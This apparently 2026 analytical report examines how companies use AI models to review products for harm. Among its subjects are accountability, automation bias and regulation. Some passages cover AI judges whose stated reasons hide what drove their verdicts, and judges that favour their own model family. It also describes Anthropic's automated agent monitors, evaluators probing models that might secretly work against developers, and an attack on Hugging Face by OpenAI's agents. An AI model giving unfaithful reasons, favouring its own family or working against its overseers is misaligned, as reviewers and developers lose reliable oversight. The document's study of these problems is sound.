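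Blind review is expensive, so researchers have also tried using AI to warn people about errors in AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in half the cases. Some doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other models' ratings of the advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without these warnings, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. But the researchers had inserted the errors, so there was no particular reason to expect the other models to make the same ones. The warnings might work less well for ChatGPT's own mistakes, since other models may make them too.

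Tracking a product after launch can reveal problems that both the AI reviewer and its human auditors missed. The company would link user complaints, police requests and news reports to the original review, then ask whether the reviewer could have foreseen the harm. For example, after hackers used Meta's account assistant to break into Instagram accounts, Meta could have reread its review of the assistant and searched for other products with the same weakness. Support for this method comes more from reasoning than from experiments, and the company learns of a problem only after someone has been harmed.

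### How new reviewers would learn

All these checks need people who can judge hard cases, and reviewers have usually learned this by working through easy ones. A junior reviewer who has read 300 harmless map updates knows what an ordinary one looks like and may notice when one shows teenagers' locations. If software handles those 300, she may see the location feature in her first week with nothing to compare it to. Green draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's point that industrial automation leaves people with the hardest tasks while taking away the practice that would prepare them.

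There is limited evidence that people lose skill by using AI. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* treats loss of skill as a long-term risk rather than a direct consequence of using such systems. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees' reasoning may weaken if they use AI to get answers, but it relies largely on opinion and survey papers. There is better evidence that inexperienced people are worse at overseeing AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. In Dratsch's experiment, the least experienced radiologists lost the most accuracy.

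A company could reserve some routine cases for training junior reviewers. If juniors did the blind reviews in the invented company's 2% audit, three of them could split the 540 cases a year, at 180 each. They could then compare their conclusions with the AI reviewer's and discuss the differences with a senior colleague. The company would have to accept that juniors miss more than experienced auditors do. It would also have to keep enough senior reviewers to teach them, even in years when the audit finds nothing and cutting senior jobs looks like an easy way to save money.

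## Who answers for a decision made by an AI reviewer

Even with good human checks, a company will eventually launch a harmful feature that its AI reviewer cleared. Someone then has to answer for the decision, which means explaining it, bearing any penalty and repairing the harm.

Suppose the social media company launched the location feature after an automated review. The product manager had written on the form that only friends could see a user's location. The AI reviewer classified the feature as a small update to the map and required the team to ask for consent and delete locations after 30 days. The team did both. An auditor who checks 40 verdicts a day, with about 12 minutes for each, accepted this one. Eight months later, a man used the map to find his sixteen-year-old former girlfriend, who had never removed him from her friends list, and attacked her.

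### Explanation, penalty and repair

The girl's parents want to know why the company let this man see where she was. The AI reviewer can generate an answer, but it may not be the real reason for its verdict. The product manager can explain what she wrote on the form, but not why the system treated the feature as minor. Only the company that runs the system can explain why it let software review features of this kind, how it had tested the software, and how many misses it was willing to accept. A regulator would probably care most about that explanation. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, notes that when something goes wrong, people expect an account of what happened, and that complex systems make it harder to work out who is responsible.

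No court can penalise an AI reviewer, which has no money, career or freedom to lose. Switching it off would inconvenience only the company. The product manager could lose her bonus or her job, and a regulator could fine the company. If the company licensed the model, it might try to recover some of the cost from the developer, depending on their contract.

To help repair the harm, the AI reviewer could search past reviews for other features that show a user's location to former partners, and the product team could switch the map off that afternoon. But only the company has the money and authority to compensate the girl and pay for a fix that delays other products.

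One of these can happen without the others. In August 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement between Meta and 29 American states over alleged harms to children and teenagers. According to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026), Meta is expected to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years and must change its products, for example by limiting teenagers to two hours a day by default. The penalty is large and the settlement requires a good deal of repair, but Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement also ended the trial before its fifth day, so the public lost a chance to hear witnesses explain the company's decisions. It left individual plaintiffs' claims unresolved.

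### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some machines act in ways for which we cannot justly hold anyone responsible. He starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual how it will behave, so she takes responsibility by switching it on. If the machine behaves differently from what the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

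A machine that learns breaks this arrangement, because it changes its own rules after leaving the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The operator didn't tell the lift to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it. If nobody had enough control over the machine, it would be unjust to blame anyone. Matthias thought society could avoid this gap in responsibility only by giving up such machines, and he considered that unrealistic.

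Unlike the lift, many AI reviewers don't learn during use, since a language model usually stays the same until its developer or the company updates it. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on such learning. Nobody wrote a rule that classified the location feature as a small update, and the developer couldn't have listed in advance every feature the model would misclassify. If the system only applies rules that staff have written, as Rob Sherman described Meta's, the gap is much smaller, because the people who wrote the rules can answer for them.

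The main reply to Matthias is that the company stays responsible because it chose to let the AI reviewer decide. The company couldn't predict a particular verdict, but it could measure how often the reviewer was wrong. If tests showed that the reviewer missed one harmful feature in ten, the company knew that some would get through. It also controlled how much to automate, what the form asked and how many auditors to hire.

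Matthias partly anticipated this. In a footnote he accepted that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without an adequate warning, but added that there might have been no safe alternative. A company that has just dismissed its human reviewers can hardly claim that it had no safe alternative, although it could argue that those reviewers missed more than the software does.

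The reply works best for penalties and compensation. Employers commonly have to pay for harm their staff cause at work, even when no manager could have foreseen the mistake, and a legislature can apply the same rule to a company's software. Blame is harder to assign. If the company tested its AI reviewer well, the product manager filled in the form honestly and the auditor did her best, the girl's parents might find nobody who deserves blame.

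That could also happen with human reviewers. An experienced reviewer might have spent a day on the location feature and not thought of former boyfriends. Matthias acknowledged that society already bears the losses from some accidents without blaming anyone. Automation could make such cases more common, because a company could no longer ask whether a particular reviewer was careless.

A company could require one of its experts to verify each verdict and take responsibility for it, but this would save the company little, because an expert who checks a verdict well enough to answer for it has to do the review again. Matthias considered the same requirement for a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, and pointed out that nobody would need the program if an expert were available to check it.

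### The moral crumple zone

Holding "the company" responsible leaves open who inside it should answer for the decision. The product manager relies on the AI reviewer, the team that runs the reviewer relies on the auditors, and the executives rely on a report that the system is accurate. When journalists and lawyers ask questions, the company may find it convenient to name one person as responsible.

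*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it. The paper begins with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who was there to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, was the one who faced possible manslaughter charges.

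Her fullest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Control room operators shut off the emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. They thought the system held too much water, because the controls didn't show the water level directly and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full. Managers had also left a clogging problem unrepaired for weeks. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation when other people had designed the controls and neglected the maintenance.

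In the invented case, the auditor is in much the same position as the operators. Her name is on the approval. An internal inquiry could correctly conclude that she "failed to identify the risk" but omit that she had 12 minutes, a form that mentioned only friends, and an AI report that listed no serious risks. Her managers had set the quota of 40 a day, and they could have learned from research on automation bias how she would perform.

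The product manager had more control, because she knew the feature well and could have asked for a human review. If the form asked how someone might misuse the map and she left the answer blank, she deserves some of the blame. If it asked only who could see a user's location, her answer was accurate, and the people who wrote the form bear more of the responsibility.

Before naming an employee as responsible for automated verdicts, a company should check that she has the time and authority to challenge them. An auditor who can spend a day on a feature, question the team and stop the launch can fairly answer for her approval. If she has only 12 minutes and can't stop anything, her signature mainly protects her managers. Whether Ofcom's signature rule for risk assessments improves accountability depends on how much time and authority the signer has.

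Elish's evidence consists of detailed accounts of a few accidents, so it doesn't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. The risk may also be different in product review, where the public rarely learns an auditor's name, though her managers would know it and they decide whether she keeps her job.

### Whether an AI reviewer leaves a better record

One argument for AI reviewers is that their decisions are easier to explain afterwards. A meeting may leave half a page of minutes, and the people who attended may remember it differently a year later. An AI reviewer can keep a record for every feature, with the form, its instructions, its verdict and several paragraphs of reasons.

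A stored record of the location feature's review would show what the product manager wrote and that the AI reviewer never mentioned former partners. But it might not show why the reviewer called the feature minor, because a language model's stated reasons are not always the ones that produced its verdict.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with six models acting as judges. Each judge chose the better of two texts and gave a short reason. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and swapped the labels to see whether the choice changed. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts.

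Swapping the dates on the factual answers moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points in favour of whichever answer carried the 2025 label. Swapping them on the creative texts moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in its reasons in those tests. Alibaba's Qwen3 mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations on the factual answers but in only 5% on the creative texts, although the dates affected its choices there nearly as much. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study that used the same measures, found that the judges' explanations never acknowledged the labels.

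Preferring a newer answer can be reasonable, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date. That reason hardly applies to a story, and in either case an auditor who read the judges' explanations wouldn't have known that the date mattered. The models are now old, and none was reviewing products or studies for harm. Still, ethical review is probably closer to judging creative work than to checking facts, because it has fewer clearly right answers. The judges' explanations acknowledged the dates less when the texts were creative.

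In the location case, a phrase on the form such as "small update to the map" might have decided the outcome. The AI reviewer's stated reasons might instead be that the feature asks for consent and limits sharing to friends. Both reasons are true and sound sensible, so an investigator could easily accept them.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had AI judges compare summaries of documents. The summaries sometimes carried true labels showing which kind of software had written each one, and sometimes false labels or meaningless badges. The judges' explanations shifted substantially to fit these labels. To reduce this, the researchers propose that the judge first write notes on each criterion, citing passages as evidence, and then score and rank the summaries from those notes alone, without changing them. This made the judges markedly less sensitive to the labels.

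A company could require its AI reviewer to quote every passage in the specification about who can see a user's position and how she can remove someone before it gives a verdict on the location feature. An auditor might then notice that nothing in the specification prompts a user to check her friends list. This requirement limits how far the system can choose evidence to fit a verdict, but it can't supply evidence that is missing from the specification.

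People also give reasons that aren't their real ones. A human reviewer who approved the feature because she was tired or liked the product manager would probably write that she approved it because it asked for consent. A lawyer could question her under oath, but she may not know what influenced her.

An investigator can rerun an AI reviewer's decision, which is impossible with a meeting. She could delete "small update" from the form, change nothing else and submit it 50 times. If the system now usually sends the feature to a human reviewer, the phrase probably changed the outcome. This works only if the company kept the exact version of the model, its settings and its instructions, and a model from an outside supplier may no longer be available. If all of these are saved, the record is better than meeting minutes, mainly because investigators can test it instead of trusting the explanation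 in it.

### What the American order requires of Meta

The Federal Trade Commission's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), part of a settlement with Meta, requires the company to review its products' privacy risks. Before it introduces or changes any product, service or practice, Meta must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards against them and whether users get proper notice. It must then record the decision, such as approval, conditional approval or rejection.

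Changes that pose a material risk need a fuller written report. The order's examples include a completely new product and one directed to minors. The report must describe the data, the risks and the safeguards, and list known safeguards that Meta chose not to use, with the reason for each. If Meta had launched the location feature and treated it as a material risk, it would have had to explain in writing why it rejected a safeguard such as a one-hour limit on sharing. That would have given the girl's parents a good part of the explanation they wanted.

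The order also names the people who must answer for the programme. Meta must appoint compliance officers, including the chief privacy officer for product, and can remove them only with the approval of a board committee of independent directors. Every quarter, these officers and Mark Zuckerberg, as chief executive, must certify that the programme complies with the order. According to the FTC (2019), a false certification would expose them personally to civil and criminal penalties. Every two years, an outside assessor must examine how well the programme works, without relying mainly on management's assertions.

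This arrangement is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because it puts personal liability on people who control budgets and staffing. But Zuckerberg may base his certification on his own knowledge, statements from staff and summaries of the written reports on material risks. If an AI reviewer files the location feature as a small update, nobody has to write a report on it, and the summaries he reads won't mention it. The feature would still appear in the quarterly list of all privacy decisions that he and the assessor receive, but at Meta's volume of reviews, that list could have thousands of entries.

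The order requires Meta to carry out the reviews, but it does not require a human to do them. It mentions "manual reviews" only as one way for Meta to monitor outside developers who use its data, alongside automated scans. It also requires Meta to adjust its programme in light of more efficient technology.

Some descriptions of the order give a different impression. An FTC fact sheet makes it sound as though people must conduct the privacy reviews, because it lists them among the new responsibilities of compliance officers and other senior staff. After the 2025 job cuts, CPO Magazine pointed out that certain positions and practices are compulsory, which is true of the compliance officers but not of the more junior staff who reviewed individual products. The order runs for 20 years from April 2020, and longer if the government sues over a violation, although CPO Magazine and Radical Compliance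 both say Meta's obligations end in 2039.

The legal question is therefore whether automated review works. Meta must test its safeguards every year, and the assessor must report any gaps. Meta could breach the order if its reviewers, AI or human, regularly missed serious privacy risks. In 2023, when people still did almost all the reviews, the FTC said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the programme, Fortune (2023) reported. The FTC proposed barring Meta from launching anything new until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied.

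Meta has fought that proposal in court. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports that an appeals court revived Meta's challenge and that the government asked the lower court in April 2026 to deny Meta's latest motion. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer has argued that the federal court, not the FTC, has authority over the settlement.

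### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act covers a wider range of harms than privacy. Under Article 34, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks from the design and use of their services. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and physical or mental well-being. Platforms must do this every year and before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must keep supporting documents for at least three years and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find.

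A map that exposes thousands of teenagers to former partners might be a systemic risk, even though one girl's stalker isn't. Someone still has to recognise that before launch, or the company won't know it needs an assessment.

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act doesn't specify whether people or software must assess a platform's risks, though other articles do require people. For example, Article 20 forbids a platform to rely on automation alone when it decides a user's complaint that a post was wrongly removed. Article 41 requires a compliance officer, a senior manager independent of the business side, whose department must make sure the company identifies its risks properly. The law gives Europeans some protection against a bad assessment, since a platform can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will examine each feature.

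Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or act as safety components in certain products. The makers of these systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying too heavily on their output, override that output and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

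An AI reviewer of product plans isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not normally apply to it. If a company used one to review a new recruitment tool, the tool would need human oversight once employers began using it, but the review could still be automatic. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

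Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right would apply if a bank's software refused someone a loan. Where the law allows an exception, such as when someone has given explicit consent, that person can usually still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. But the right seems not to cover the girl's case, despite the severe consequences for her, because the AI reviewer's decision was about a map.

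Article 35 of the same regulation fits product review better. It requires an organisation to assess the effect on people's privacy before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put their rights at high risk. If the organisation has a data protection officer, it must seek that officer's advice. Tracking teenagers' live locations would very probably qualify. The company could have an AI system draft the assessment, but if the draft left out who might be watching the map, the regulator would hold the company responsible.

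## Whether an AI reviewer can be independent of the company that runs it

The company responsible for the location feature also owns the AI reviewer that cleared it. A reviewer is independent if the party under review can't stop it from reaching and reporting an unwelcome finding, or punish it for doing so. In-house reviewers, human or AI, usually don't meet this standard because the company sets their rules and can remove them, and the product team writes the description they judge.

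### Removal, rules and descriptions

Suppose a human reviewer wants to delay the location feature three weeks before launch. The company can dismiss her or move her team somewhere it has less influence, as staff feared when Google transferred DeepMind's responsibility team. But she can refuse to approve the feature, complain to the board, resign or talk to a newspaper. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he published a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that his departure helped drive a surge of anxiety about AI.

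If the company replaces its AI reviewer with a model that flags less, nobody resigns, and outsiders may never find out. However, fear of dismissal affects what human reviewers are willing to write. Some of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed felt that objecting loudly put their careers at risk. An AI reviewer has no career to protect, so it has no such reason to go easier on the chief executive's favourite project than on a minor update.

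That advantage is smaller than it looks, because language models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, and the company chooses the model. A company can select a lenient reviewer without threatening anyone by trying three models and keeping the one that causes the fewest delays.

The company can also change the rules by adding a sentence to the AI reviewer's instructions, such as "Treat location sharing between confirmed friends as low risk". Every later review would follow it. A manager who wanted the same result from ten human reviewers would have to tell all ten, and any of them could argue, apply the rule loosely or leak it.

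Written instructions to an AI reviewer are also evidence, though. If the company keeps every version, a regulator can find the sentence and the date when somebody added it, whereas a manager's spoken hint to a human reviewer leaves no written record. An outside body could also keep 200 past cases that the company has never seen and run them through the AI reviewer after each change. If the reviewer flagged 60 of them in March and 35 in April, the company would have to explain the difference. This would make an AI reviewer easier to check than a human team, but only if the company had to allow the test.

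Human and AI reviewers both depend on the product team's description of a feature. A person can learn more by opening the prototype or asking an engineer, who may mention that blocked users stay on the map for a day, but an AI reviewer that receives only a form can't. According to Protti, Meta's newer system scans code as well as proposals. Software could also read every design note for a feature, which no human reviewer has time to do, but the company decides whether to give it those documents.

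### The dispute at Google, 2020 and 2021

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google parted with them within three months of each other. Gebru and several colleagues had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models. Fortune (2020) reported that Gebru and Google agreed that the dispute began when Google asked her to withdraw the paper from a conference, but disagreed about the rest.

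Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the researchers had submitted the paper before completing the company's review process, according to VentureBeat. He said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", The Next Web (2020) reported. In his account, Gebru listed conditions for staying and said she would otherwise leave and agree on an end date, and Google accepted her resignation.

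Gebru said Google fired her. She had written to an email list for women and their allies in Google's AI research division, accusing the company of paying lip service to diversity. She said her managers called the message "inconsistent with the duties of a manager" and ended her employment immediately.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Gebru may have offered to leave at a later date, and Google may have used the offer to remove her immediately because of the email. MIT Technology Review (2020) noted that many details of the sequence were unclear. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest.

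Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. She also objected to a "sensitive topics" review that the company introduced in 2020 to keep research papers on subjects such as the oil industry from causing the company legal or regulatory trouble. She feared the review could lead to censorship, according to a Reuters report quoted in Mind Matters' *Another AI Ethics Head at Google Gets Fired Over Diversity Issues* (2021).

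Google dismissed Meg Mitchell on 19 February 2021. Axios's *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reported Google's statement that she had repeatedly violated its code of conduct and security policies, partly by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) reported that Mitchell had written that Gebru's firing traumatised the team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". She may have broken the security rules, and Google may also have examined her conduct more closely because she had criticised it.

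The cases of Gebru and Mitchell show that in-house critics' jobs aren't secure, though both were researchers, so their cases aren't direct evidence of what happens to a reviewer who blocks a launch. Google set the rules on what its researchers could publish and employed the people who objected to those rules. The protest didn't get Gebru her job back, but it made the dispute public. If Google had instead edited an AI reviewer's instructions so that it commented less on the risks of language models, there might have been no protest, because only the people who made the edit would have known about it.

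### Models that judge their own family

AI companies that review products with their own models have a further problem, which is that the reviewer may repeat the product's mistakes. Suppose a company's chatbot tells a lonely fourteen-year-old that it misses him when he logs off. An AI reviewer from the same family of models has learned from much the same data and feedback, so whatever led the chatbot to treat the message as kind may lead the reviewer to do the same. A human reviewer may be loyal to her employer, but her idea of what is good for a child doesn't come from the training that produced the chatbot.

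A model may also favour text from its own family. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, measured how much more often a judge preferred a related model's answers than human raters did, then subtracted the same excess for six control judges. For example, if people prefer a model's answers in 50% of comparisons, a judge from the same family does so in 60%, and the control judges average 54%, the judge's self-preference is 10 − 4, or 6 percentage points. AI judges may share preferences that people lack, such as a liking for longer answers, and without the subtraction some of that would count as favouritism. The result was positive for most pairs of judge and related model and for most criteria, which indicates a real but not universal bias.

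There is some doubt about what such tests measure, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) sets out to check them. A model that has learned something false may repeat it in an answer and then, as a judge, approve that answer because of the same error. It would approve the same error in anyone's answer. The outcome for the fourteen-year-old is the same whether the reviewer favours related models or shares their mistakes, but the remedies differ. Hiding which model wrote a text may reduce favouritism, but it does nothing about shared mistakes. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) gives some reason to try hiding authorship, since it links biased verdicts to labels that attribute a text to the judge or to another model.

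Giving an AI reviewer written criteria, as product reviews often do, would not necessarily stop it from favoring its own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studies this bias in models that score text against such criteria. But studies like this test how models judge text, so they don't show that a model would be lenient about its maker's launch plans. A company could test for that by giving the reviewer the same plan twice, once under the company's own name and once under a competitor's.

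The company could also use another company's model as its reviewer. That should reduce favouritism towards the company's own text, but it protects less well against mistakes, because models from different companies can make the same ones, as Rao and Callison-Burch found.

### Anthropic's models as judges of Anthropic's work

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. "Leads" is AL4, which means AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic worked out the levels from internal records, including workplace messages on Slack.

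In its post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings. A Claude model may therefore have read an exchange between an engineer and Claude and decided which of them led the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work and the lack of a standard method.

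A bias could run in either direction. A model that overrates its own family's work might give Claude too much credit, but Slack messages could also leave out much of what Claude did. Anthropic's interests are mixed too, because a high figure may impress investors but alarm regulators. The company could check for bias by comparing the model's ratings with blind ratings by people. A steady bias would affect the trend less than the level, provided the rating model stayed the same from February to August.

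Anthropic also relies on software to supervise the AI agents that do this work. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. Software therefore chooses which flagged transcripts people see, about one in 2,000. Since no team could read them all, it matters whether anyone also reads a random sample of the other 99,950.

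In the same year, Anthropic used automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research themselves, to mitigate ten target alignment failures. An alignment failure occurs when a model behaves in a way its developers didn't intend. The value of the result depends on who chose the targets. If staff chose ten failures they already knew how to measure, the result is useful evidence that AI can help fix known faults, but it doesn't show that AI can find the failures that matter most to users, such as a chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking all night. If the automated researchers had picked the targets themselves, they might have picked the ones they could fix. An outsider with no stake could choose a fairer set.

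### Outsiders inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made a similar pledge. The aim was to let outsiders see what employees see.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, comes closest to this. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic said it couldn't veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could question in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights.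 SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing what Anthropic says about chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

METR had already reached findings that Anthropic might not have welcomed. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, because of faults such as a staff survey with too small a sample. In November, it published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on the August edition. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR also said the public report understated how far progress was speeding up.

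But readers couldn't check much of this. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a serious reason when the feared harm is a faster race, but it would be much weaker for a map of where a danger is, because publishing the map would mainly help the people exposed to it.

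OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November with four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics said that the terms fell well short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can interview, and Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

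OpenAI controls much of what the assessors hear, which resembles the problem with the product team's form. Von Arx said employees "tell you what you're missing", and a reviewer might learn about the blocked users on the map from them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz takes a more balanced view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), arguing that the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, though the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

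Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. As at Google, the company cited confidentiality rules and the staff suspected another motive. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would weaken any outside assessment, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

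Outside evaluators depend on the companies in other ways, too. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

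### What the outside checks cover

This work addresses severe risks that deserve attention, but none of it would cover the location feature. A company could pass every one of these assessments and still launch a map that helps a man find his former girlfriend. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what OpenAI's assessors examine. Apollo looks at whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR looks at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest training run. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire studies models during training. At Anthropic, METR has studied how fast AI is speeding up research, and SecureBio works on weapons.

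The White House accord of 29 September has a broader membership but no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, so it apparently thinks it can partly meet them without an outside review of its consumer features. For Meta, whose automated risk review affects far more ordinary users, what an auditor examines will matter more than the promise to have one.

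State measures could make audits harder to avoid. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. A company can't end a compulsory audit after an unwelcome finding. A register would make auditors easier to identify, but a company could still hire the most lenient one on the list. Neither measure would do much about the location feature unless auditors had to examine harm to ordinary users as well as catastrophic risks.

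The EU's Digital Services Act does cover such harm. Its Article 37 requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit of their risk assessments and other duties at least once a year. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services connected with the matters under audit in the previous 12 months. This rule addresses the kind of conflict the evaluators' letter described, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. An annual audit can't examine every feature, though it could test an AI reviewer that does.

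Auditors may rely on AI too. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, spending six days on site in total. They acknowledged in their report that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", and that the agents' judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human researchers. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators had little choice with that much material, and disclosing their reliance on AI let readers discount the findings accordingly.

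If an outside auditor uses the audited company's model to read the company's records, the audit could be biased in favor of models from the same family. Free access to the model makes it tempting to use.
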